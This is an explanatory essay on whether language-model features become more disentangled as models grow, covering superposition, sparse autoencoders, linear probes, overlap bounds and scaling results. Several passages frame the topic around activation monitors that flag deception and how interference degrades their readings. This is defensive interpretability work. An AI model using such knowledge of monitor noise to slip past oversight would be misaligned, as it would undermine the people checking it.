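# Whether internal features become more disentangled as language models grow

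## What "disentangled" means and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. For each piece, it computes long lists of numbers, called representations. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have found that these numbers encode recognisable properties of the text, such as being in French, mentioning a dog or making a false statement. A single number usually helps encode many properties. Researchers call a representation more *disentangled* the more cleanly it separates these properties. Experiments are needed to determine whether larger models separate them more cleanly.

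A monitor is a classifier that reads a model's activations and flags signs of deception or other misconduct. Developers would like to build one on a small model, where experiments cost less, and then use it on a large model. It is useful there only if something about the small model's features carries over.

### Activations, neurons and features

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns each token a starting vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which an attention block moves information between tokens and an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that the state after layer ℓ, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, is

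h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention block has made its addition. This running sum is the *residual stream*, and its length is the model's *width*. The numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token are its *activations* there.

The MLP block computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ expands the vector h into a longer list, whose entries are the *neurons*. The function σ acts on each neuron separately, and W₂ brings the result back to the original width. In the simplest case σ is a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. Because σ treats neurons one by one, it makes sense to ask what a given neuron responds to. This reason doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses word vectors to explain why, showing that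 if you multiply the vectors by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the next set of weights, you get an identical model.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. If the directions are w₁, w₂ and so on, the activation is a weighted sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present. This working assumption has known exceptions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions.

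### Superposition and interference

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. A model can represent more than d features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*.

Picture a clock face with three arrows of length 1 running from the centre to twelve, four and eight o'clock. These are three features in two dimensions. Any two arrows stand 120 degrees apart, so the cosine of the angle between them is −½ (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, −1 opposite directions). To read the strength of the first feature, multiply the activation by its arrow:

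w₁·h = f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃.

The last two terms are *interference*, the error that other active features introduce. If only the second feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are −½, 1 and −½, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving the exact answer. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU leaves the right features at half their strength. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and h is zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can distinguish this case from an input with no features. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial sparse features and found this triangle among the arrangements that emerged.

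A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, while a *monosemantic* neuron responds to only one. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other.

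### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) estimates one from activations alone. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, an encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of numbers fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ), and a decoder rebuilds x approximately as a constant plus the sum of the fᵢdᵢ, where each dᵢ is a learned direction. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty, λ times the sum of fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, which drives most of the fᵢ to zero. The result is a dictionary whose entries, called *latents*, are candidates for features of the model. The three dictionaries held about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token,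 and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the originals.

A *linear probe* starts instead from a concept the researcher has chosen. The researcher labels texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, runs the subject model on each, and saves the activations h at one layer. Logistic regression or a similar method then finds a vector b and a constant c for which b·h + c is high on the first group and low on the second. A good score on fresh texts means that the information is present in linear form, but the model may not use it. Shi and colleagues treat readability and causal use as separate levels of claim. To test use, researchers intervene, often with a *steering vector*, a direction that they add to the activations while the model runs. For example, if adding a "happy" direction makes the model's text more cheerful, that shows the direction affects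 the output.

Probe studies often report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe for deception scores two deceptive texts 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones 0.6 and 0.1. The deceptive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag every text.

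### Four questions under one word

The LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* observes that disentangled representation learning, an older subfield of machine learning, almost always assumes a handful of underlying factors, far fewer than the model has dimensions. Work on language models cannot assume that, and in this work "disentangled" refers to at least four different measurements.

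*How much feature directions overlap* depends on the angles between them. Elhage and colleagues project all the other features onto one feature's direction and add up the squares of the projections. The total is 0 if the feature has its direction to itself, ½ for each arrow on the clock face, and 1 or more if the other features together can produce as strong a reading as the feature itself. Researchers know the feature directions in an artificial network, but in a real one they must use a stand-in, such as the vectors for individual tokens, and the result is only as good as the stand-in. Less overlap is also not always better. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that models use overlap to encode how related features are connected.

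*How selective single neurons are* depends on the neuron axes as well as the features, as the 45-degree turn showed, and also on who describes the neuron. According to the LessWrong essay, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, under 2%. Some of the other neurons may follow a single concept that has no short description, or none that the describer knows. A commenter on the essay imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's value rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher calls it polysemantic.

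The number of SAE latents needed to explain an activation means little without the SAE's reconstruction error and dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) distinguish dictionary size from description length, the largest number of entries needed for any one input. Their example is a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The new word shortens descriptions of that scene but is awkward for describing a tree in a field. A low count can therefore come from a dictionary with entries for common combinations, as well as from a model with disentangled features. A good SAE score also needs a baseline. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

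A probe measures how well a labelled concept separates linearly. The researcher chooses which concepts to label and what text to collect, so the result covers only those concepts on that kind of text. A concept that separates linearly within one kind of input may not have the same direction in other kinds. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 image models on the step from two to three, shown as dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. They always detected a consistent direction for the step within each kind of image, but the direction carried over detectably from one kind to another in only 46.9% of cases.

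Researchers are still introducing new measures. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) fit a cone-shaped region to the activations of a concept and define a "disentanglement score" as the share of examples inside the region that have the concept. The sample is balanced, so a score of 0.5 means no separation. Two papers can therefore both report that disentanglement rose with model size while using entirely different measures.

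### Separable concepts with overlapping directions

Overlap and separability are the easiest of these to confuse. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the difference with the features "cat" and "happy"; the numbers here are chosen for easy arithmetic. If the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.8, 0.6), their cosine is 0.8 and the angle between them is about 37 degrees, far from a right angle. Linear probes can still separate these overlapping directions, because the cat probe (1, −4/3) and the happy probe (0, 5/3) each give 1 on their own feature's direction and 0 on the other.

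| Text | Activation | Reading along the cat direction | Cat probe | Happy probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Happy | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and happy | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Very happy, no cat | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.6 | 0 | 2 |

Both probes have a perfect AUROC of 1. Reading along the cat direction itself would rank the very happy text above the plain cat text and give an AUROC of 0.83. The probes work because each is at right angles to the *other* feature's direction, which is all that exact reading requires. Garg and colleagues prove that a layer can have many features whose directions are all nearly parallel, and linear probes can still read every feature to within a small error, provided that few are active at once and the layer is wide enough.

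However, the overlap makes the probes more sensitive to noise. The cat probe has length 5/3, so random noise in the activations affects its reading 1.67 times as much as it would if the directions were at right angles. At an angle of six degrees, the factor is nearly ten. The overlap also means that a vector that detects a concept well can be a poor one to steer with. Adding the happy direction to an activation leaves the cat reading unchanged, but adding the happy *probe* lowers it by about 2.2.

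Even if we measure only separability, the conclusion can depend on which score we use. Shi and colleagues put two rare features in a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂ with each feature either 0 or 1. A linear readout explains half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are, so the representation looks only half successful. But if each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, the same readout separates present from absent almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.995.

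### What "larger" can mean

A model can be larger in width, depth (the number of layers), parameters (the adjustable weights) or the amount of text it was trained on. Width matters most directly for superposition because it sets the number of dimensions that features must share. Parameter count is a loose guide to width. A standard transformer layer has roughly 12 times the width squared in weights, so halving the width and quadrupling the number of layers keeps the count about the same. Depth and training data affect which features a model learns. A larger model may have more dimensions but also more features to represent, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether its features are less crowded.

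Comparisons between models from different developers also reflect differences in design. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the cosines between token vectors in dozens of open models, with widths typically between 768 and 8,192, and took the mean plus two standard deviations as each model's tolerance for overlap. The models fell into two groups, one with a tolerance above 0.2 and one below 0.1, and the models in the low-tolerance group were generally wider. Size could explain this split, but so could design, because nearly all the models in the high-tolerance group use the same matrix to take in tokens and to output predictions, which could itself increase overlap. This design choice does not perfectly match the split between the groups, and Guha leaves the cause open.

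Comparing models within a family, which one developer builds to one design and trains on the same data at several sizes, removes much of this confusion but not all of it. Width, depth and parameter count usually rise together within a family, and if every model sees the same text, the largest gets the least text per parameter. To vary width alone, researchers have to train models for that purpose.

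## How much feature directions overlap as models get wider

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) set out to explain why larger models predict text better. They trained small artificial networks that differed only in width, then looked for the same pattern in open language models. They found that the mean squared overlap between feature directions falls roughly in inverse proportion to width, so doubling the width roughly halves the overlap. Whether the features of a wider model are also easier to tell apart is a separate question that depends on how many of them are active at once.

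### The toy model

Liu and colleagues adapted a network from Elhage and colleagues. Its input is a list x of n made-up features instead of text. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to rebuild the originals:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the network uses W both to write the features and to read them. The constants b are adjustable, and a negative one filters out small amounts of interference. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance that the researchers assign to each feature.

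The network had 5 dimensions in which to represent 20 features. When every feature was active in every input, it represented the five most important features as directions at right angles to each other and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions. A version without the ReLU kept only the five most important features, no matter how rare features were.

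Liu and colleagues made the features differ in frequency instead of importance. Feature i is present with probability pᵢ, and when present, its strength is a random number between 0 and 2. The average number of active features, E, is the sum of the pᵢ, and they set it to 1 in most experiments. They write the network as h = Wᵀx and y = ReLU(Wh + b), so the direction of feature i is now row i of W. The loss is the squared difference between y and x, summed over all features. Their larger networks had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, and their smaller ones had 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100.

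### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues controlled the degree of superposition without changing the data by adjusting weight decay, which normally shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With positive weight decay, the rows for rare features shrink to zero and the network loses those features. For negative values, they changed the rule to push every row towards length 1 at each step, which keeps a direction for every feature. They counted a feature as represented if its row was longer than ½. In *weak superposition*, the fraction of represented features is about m/n, or one feature per dimension. In *strong superposition*, the fraction is close to 1, and all n features share the m dimensions.

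In the weak regime, nearly all the error comes from the features the network drops. The square of an active feature's strength averages 4/3, so the loss is about 4/3 times the sum of pᵢ over those features. How fast the loss falls with the width m depends on the data. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

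In the strong regime, the error comes from overlap between feature directions. If only feature j is active, output i receives a contribution proportional to wᵢ·wⱼ, and the squared error grows with the square of that overlap. In this regime, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the feature frequencies declined exponentially, as a power law or linearly, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 respectively. When the frequencies are very uneven, with α above 1.5, the exponent rises to about 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues observed this rule but did not derive it. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) used a different toy set-up and found a somewhat steeper exponent of 1.30 for widths from 32 to 512.

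At equal width, the networks in strong superposition had lower loss than those in weak superposition. Feature directions overlapped less in the weak-superposition networks, but only because those networks didn't represent most of the features. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that a model is better unless we also know how many features it represents.

### The limit on how far directions can spread

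The 1/m law has a geometric origin. If ν vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, and ν is larger than m, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))).

The proof uses a ν × ν table of the cosines between all pairs of vectors, with 1s on the diagonal. The table's eigenvalues add up to ν, and at most m of them are nonzero, because the vectors span at most m dimensions. The squared entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, giving ν²/m. Subtracting ν for the diagonal and dividing by the number of other entries, ν(ν − 1), gives κ². The *mean* squared overlap is therefore at least κ², so the largest overlap is at least κ. For the three arrows on the clock face, ν = 3 and m = 2 give κ = ½, so no other arrangement makes their largest overlap smaller.

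For 50,000 vectors, about the size of a language model's vocabulary:

- in 1,000 dimensions, κ = √(49,000 / (1,000 × 49,999)) ≈ 0.031, an angle of 88.2 degrees;
- in 4,000 dimensions, κ = √(46,000 / (4,000 × 49,999)) ≈ 0.015, an angle of 89.1 degrees.

When the number of vectors ν is much larger than the width m, the floor κ is close to 1/√m, so quadrupling the width halves it. Adding more vectors then hardly changes the floor. A million vectors in 4,000 dimensions have a floor of 0.016, barely above the floor for 50,000, so average overlap is a poor measure of how crowded a space is.

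A set of vectors can reach the floor exactly only if it has at most m(m + 1)/2 members. In the strongly superposed toy networks, about m²/2 features, mostly common ones, had rows longer than 1, and the mean squared overlap among them was close to κ². Rarer features had shorter rows and larger overlaps, and in some runs their mean squared overlap stayed near 1 as the width grew. Extra width reduced overlap least for rare features, which is a problem for a monitor whose target seldom appears in ordinary text.

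### Overlap in four families of language models

For real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. They took its direction from the language model head, the matrix that turns the final state of the residual stream into a score for every next token. They analysed OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and the four sizes of GPT-2. For each model, they scaled the rows of the head to length 1 and averaged the squared cosine over all pairs of rows.

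The averages fell roughly as 1/m. Liu and colleagues call these data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them. They also found that no token's row had a length near zero, although the vocabularies are far larger than the widths, and concluded that language models are in strong superposition.

They also fitted the models' loss on four collections of text, assuming that it equals C/m^a plus a constant, where m is the model's width. C and a were the same for all the models, but the constant could differ for each pairing of model family and text collection. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they combined published trends for how loss varies with parameter count and how parameter count varies with width, and obtained a = 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are close to the toy model's 1.

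Width was not the only thing that varied, however, since the wider models in these families are generally deeper too. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the effects by writing the loss as

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀,

where τ measures training time, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the uncertainty in language that no model can remove. The formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla losses, but they consider the evidence on width and depth in Pythia less conclusive because those models cover a limited range of sizes. If depth grows in proportion to width, the terms 1/m and 1/ℓ have the same shape, and no fit can separate them. Liu and Gore met exactly this problem in a third family, Farseer. An exponent near 1 is therefore what overlap would produce, but depth could produce it as well. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the 2025 measurements support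 one interpretation of the head and leave open what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

### Random vectors show the same trend

A 1/m trend in the mean squared cosine is no evidence that training separates directions, because an untrained head would show it too. Vectors pointing in random directions have a mean squared cosine of exactly 1/m, where m is the width. At width 1,000 that is 0.00100, and the lowest possible value for 50,000 vectors is 0.00098. At width 4,000 the values are 0.00025 and 0.00023. Even the best possible arrangement is only 2% below the random value at width 1,000 and 8% below it at width 4,000.

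The spread of the overlaps is more informative than their mean square. In the toy networks, Liu and colleagues found that overlaps among common features were more uniform than those among random vectors, except when feature frequencies were very uneven. For the language models, they report only the mean square.

Guha's tolerance for a model is the mean cosine between its input token vectors plus two standard deviations. It can be used to compare overlap in real models with chance. For random vectors in m dimensions, the tolerance would be 2/√m, regardless of how many vectors there are.

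| Model | Width | Tolerance | Random vectors | Ratio | Guha's capacity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 2.2 | 120 million |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5,120 | 0.053 | 0.028 | 1.9 | 15 million |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 5,120 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 2.0 | 29 million |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8,192 | 0.061 | 0.022 | 2.8 | 8.5 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 | 6.4 million |
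| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 2.0 | 44 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 | 122 billion |

All seven models have more overlap than random vectors would. In both families the excess is greatest in the widest model, which therefore looks the most entangled relative to chance. Width quadruples from Llama 3.1 8B to 405B, which would halve the tolerance if the vectors were random, but the tolerance falls by only 13%. Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B have the same width, and the 32B model has slightly more overlap. The three smallest Qwen 2.5 models, which the table omits, all have tolerances above 0.2, so including them would show a steep fall with size. The larger models show no steady trend. Some of the excess overlap is harmless because it comes from related tokens, such as "cat" and "cats".

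### Tokens are not concepts

Both sets of measurements concern tokens. Models in a family generally share a vocabulary, so the number of token vectors stays about the same as width grows. The number of concepts may grow with width, whereas the toy experiments held n fixed while m varied.

Guha hypothesizes that features face much the same constraints as token vectors because both occupy the residual stream. But Guha also found that in models with separate input and output matrices, a token's input and output vectors are nearly at right angles, and the overlaps within the two matrices are distributed differently. If two sets of vectors for the same tokens can differ this much, neither is a reliable guide to how a middle layer arranges the directions for features such as deception and sarcasm.

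### Interference depends on how many features are active

A monitor's reading includes the combined interference from all the other active features. Suppose k other features are active at strength 1, and their overlaps with the monitored direction are positive as often as negative, with a mean square of 1/m. The error in the reading is the sum of these k overlaps. Positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so their mean squares add to give a mean squared error of k/m.

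The table applies this to a monitor that reports a feature as present when its reading exceeds ½. The last column assumes the errors are normally distributed.

| Width m | Active features k | k/m | Typical error √(k/m) | False alarms per 100,000 absent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.22 | about 1,270 |
| 4,000 | 50 | 0.0125 | 0.11 | fewer than 1 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.22 | about 1,270 |

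Quadrupling a model's width halves the overlap between any two feature directions. This nearly eliminates false alarms if 50 features are active in both models, but doesn't reduce them if the number of active features rises from 50 to 200 in the wider model.

The toy experiments agree with this calculation. At a width of 63, Liu and colleagues raised the average number of active features E and found that the loss rose roughly in proportion. The loss also falls as 1/m, so it behaves like E/m. But they held E fixed whenever they varied the width, which corresponds to moving from the first row of the table to the second. Whether real models move to the second row or the third has to be measured, but nobody can count the active features of a language model directly, and counts of the neurons it needs per token are only a rough substitute.

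The k/m rule can overestimate or underestimate interference. A trained probe can do better than the rule predicts by turning away from the features that interfere most, as the cat probe did from the happy direction. But features that tend to occur together may have overlaps of the same sign, and then the errors add up instead of cancelling. With 50 active features and overlaps of 0.031, the total error could reach 1.6, which is larger than the signal. At width 4,000 it could still reach 0.76.

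### How many features a given width can hold

Garg and colleagues calculate how wide a layer must be, in the worst case, for linear probes to read all n features to within a fixed error ε, whichever k of them are active. A width proportional to k² log n is enough, and about (k²/log k) × log(n/k) is necessary.

The first half of the result has a short proof. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε to any reading. Random directions meet this condition once the width reaches a constant times k² log n/ε². The second half is harder to prove because the probes may point in different directions from the features, so showing that some feature directions must overlap is not enough.

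The width a layer needs therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on the total number of features. Going from a million features to a billion multiplies log n by 1.5, so a layer 1.5 times as wide is enough. Doubling the number of features that can be active together takes about four times the width. A monitor with a worst-case guarantee thus needs more width than the k/m rule suggests, because if the number of active features grows in proportion to width, the average error stays the same but the guarantee gets worse.

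A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features consistent with the activation needs a width of only about k log(n/k). Unlike a linear probe, however, it has to solve an optimisation problem for every input. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a constant and an activation function to the probe does not remove the k² width requirement. All these results describe the best possible arrangement of directions, which training may not find.

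Guha estimates capacity from measurements instead. A computer search arranged up to 32,000 vectors so that their largest overlap ε was as small as possible, and the results fit the formula

n ≤ m × exp(mε²/C), with C ≈ 1.29.

Guha then inserts each model's width and tolerance into the formula. For Llama 2 7B, with width 4,096 and tolerance 0.0645, the simple formula gives about 2 billion directions, and a version with more fitted constants gives about 40 million. Both versions fit the search results well but diverge at sizes far beyond them. Guha recommends using capacity only to compare models.

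Even as a comparison between models, the estimate does not always rise with width. For Qwen 2.5, it falls from 120 million at 7B to 15 million at 14B because the wider model has a lower tolerance for overlap, which leaves room for fewer features under this formula. The estimate depends exponentially on the square of that tolerance. The estimates are also upper limits on the number of available directions, and a model may use only a small fraction of them.

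The inputs also don't match the formula, which describes the largest overlap in a set of vectors. A model's tolerance is its average overlap plus two standard deviations, a level that some token pairs exceed. Guha notes that there would be only about 277 random directions at this width if their largest overlap were 0.0645, far fewer than the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, and infers that training packs vectors more efficiently than chance. But 0.0645 is the model's tolerance, not its largest overlap. Measured the same way as Llama 2 7B, random vectors have a tolerance of 0.031, about half the trained model's.

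### Do equally good models have the same features?

Width also poses a problem for the theory of superposition. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that two common assumptions cannot both be true. One is that superposition within layers fully explains how models represent features. The other is that features are universal, meaning that two models trained on the same data to the same performance learn identical features.

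Katta starts by observing that a transformer's loss depends mainly on its parameter count and hardly on its shape. For example, model A with width 1,000 and 48 layers has about as many parameters as model B with width 2,000 and 12 layers, so the two should reach about the same loss. If features are universal, both models learn the same set, say 4.8 million features. If these are spread evenly over the layers, A has 100,000 features per layer and B has 400,000, which is 100 features per dimension in A and 200 in B.

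B must therefore represent twice as many features per dimension, which is possible only if they are sparser. But how often a feature occurs depends on the text, which is the same for both models. By the k/m rule, B's interference doubles because it has four times as many active features per layer in twice as many dimensions. Katta concludes that one of the two assumptions must be wrong. If the argument is right, a wider model of the same size is more entangled.

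The argument depends on each feature belonging to a single layer. But a feature that an early layer writes to the residual stream can be present many layers later. If every feature stayed in the stream throughout, both models would hold all 4.8 million at every layer, and B would have half as many per dimension as A, which would reverse the conclusion. Katta considers features that spread across several layers, but replies that B has fewer neurons in total, so the conflict returns if the number of features grows in proportion to neurons. The bound used in the argument also sets only a minimum width. A model well above that minimum could pack its features twice as tightly without violating the bound, and Katta does not show that real models are near the limit.

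Equal loss is also weak evidence that two models have identical features. In Liu and Gore's fit to the Chinchilla models, the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, and ratios from about 20 to 180 raise reducible loss by less than 5%. A and B are both inside this range, with ratios of 21 and 167. The fitted formula gives them combined width and depth terms within about 1% of each other, but the width term is 86% of the total in A and only 43% in B. Crowded representations therefore add more to A's loss, while having few layers to compute with adds more to B's. Two models can predict text equally well but differ in how much their features interfere, so a monitor that works on one could have a different level of noise on the other.

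## When overlapping directions reflect related meanings

Features in ordinary text are correlated. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. The interference calculations so far treat overlap as a source of noise, which is right when features occur independently, as they did in the toy networks. If features are correlated, the arrangement with the least overlap may not be the best one, so less overlap in a larger model isn't necessarily an improvement.

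### Why correlated features can share a direction

Take two features with strengths a and b, whose directions u and v have length 1 and stand at an angle θ. The activation is h = a·u + b·v, and reading it along u gives

u·h = a + b cos θ.

Let a stand for Christmas and b for December, each either 0 or 1 and present in 10% of passages. If the angle θ between their directions has cos θ = ½, the reading along the Christmas direction is a + ½b. When the two occur independently, the reading averages 1.05 in passages with Christmas and 0.05 in the others. The gap is 1, the same as without overlap, and December only makes the readings more variable. If 90% of Christmas passages also mention December, only about 1% of the others do, and the averages become 1.45 and 0.006. The overlap then widens the gap to 1.44, making Christmas easier to detect against other noise. This benefit depends on the correlation,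 because a passage about December without Christmas still gives a reading of ½.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) works out how correlation between features affects the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. In the extreme case, two features always have the same strength, so their strengths a and b are equal. The network can then represent both with the same vector, of length 1/√2 instead of 1. Reading the first feature gives ½a + ½b, which equals a. The ½b is interference from the second feature, and it replaces the half of the signal lost by shortening the vector. The two features fit into one dimension, and their squared lengths add up to 1 instead of 2.

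The same holds for larger groups. If the strengths of d features vary along only m independent directions, a network of width m can rebuild all of them exactly, using feature vectors whose squared lengths add up to m. Keeping the features apart and filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a total squared length of about d. Weight decay penalises squared length, so it favours the first arrangement. Real text meets this condition only approximately, but the ReLU can remove some of the resulting error.

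In a small experiment, Prieto and colleagues gave a network 12 features with circular correlations, like those of the months. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10, it placed them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference. With 12, each feature had its own direction at right angles to the rest, so the features no longer overlapped and their arrangement no longer showed which ones were neighbours.

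They then used real text from a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out words such as "the", and recorded which ones appeared in each passage of 20 lines or paragraphs. The network had to compress this record and then reconstruct it. The months again formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December". The clearest case of useful interference was "Beatles". When the input contained only that word, the network recovered almost none of its value, but in real passages the reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance. Other words in the passage improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles".

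Prieto and colleagues found that words with related meanings formed distinct clusters at width 200 and weaker ones at width 800, but adding weight decay made the clusters distinct again. The directions for the months were at right angles to each other at a width where those for the Roman numerals still overlapped. Features therefore did not all separate at the same width, and weight decay could reverse the effect of width. This network only reconstructs lists of words, so it shows that correlation can produce overlap, but not how much of the overlap in a language model comes from correlation.

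### Angles that match human judgements

Psychologists have long asked people to rate words on scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. The ratings are strongly correlated, and people tend to rate the things they call soft as kind too. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) tested whether the angles between directions in language models follow the same pattern. They used a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, covering 301 words and 28 scales, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale.

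The models were Gemma 3 at 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For each rating scale, the researchers took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one input token vector from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences to get an axis. The cosines between words and axes correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the rating scale. The axes also overlapped. In the 12B model, many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Across pairs, the cosine between two axes correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between the same two rating scales in the survey.

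Kozlowski and colleagues also tried removing the overlap with *whitening*, a transformation that makes the token vectors vary equally and independently in all directions. The match between words and human ratings fell by about 20%, so some of the overlap had carried information about meaning.

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline moved to the middle layers, where developers usually place monitors, and compared Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 70B. For each of 360 words, they averaged the activations from four prompts, such as a request to define the word, to get a vector. They built 32 axes from pairs of opposites as before. Correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8 and were slightly higher in the smaller Llama. Repeating the analysis on Qwen3 1.7B and 32B gave similar results.

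The two models differed more in how closely their axes were bunched together. The three directions that captured the most variation among the 32 axes accounted for over 45% of it in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model. Axes at right angles would give 9%, and random ones only slightly more. The axes are therefore far from orthogonal in both models, though somewhat closer to it in the larger one. But the axes were read 30% of the way through the small model and 50% of the way through the large one, so size was not the only thing that varied.

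A steering test showed that the angles between the axes affect behaviour. The researchers added one axis to a word's activations and asked the model to choose between opposites on another scale. The choice shifted roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. These side effects were much weaker in the 70B model, but the effect on the intended scale was also about ten times weaker. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger model's resistance to steering, so it may not reflect disentanglement.

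The pattern of angles can be similar in two models even if the amount of overlap differs, since halving every cosine would leave their correlation with human judgements unchanged. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared all 536,130 cosines among 1,036 concept vectors across three models. It concluded that the patterns were similar enough for one model to be used in place of the others on broad questions about which concepts are neighbours.

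Related concepts can also be systematically at right angles. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared general concepts, such as "animal", with more specific ones, such as "dog". In Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, the difference between the specific vector and the general one was on average orthogonal to the general one. Replacing the general concept with a random unrelated one broke the pattern. The vectors for "dog" and "animal" can therefore overlap while what distinguishes a dog from other animals lies in a separate direction.

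### Incidental and structural interference

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) names the two reasons for overlap. *Incidental interference* arises when a model reuses dimensions for unrelated features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. *Structural interference* arises when features share dimensions because they are related, like the days of the week.

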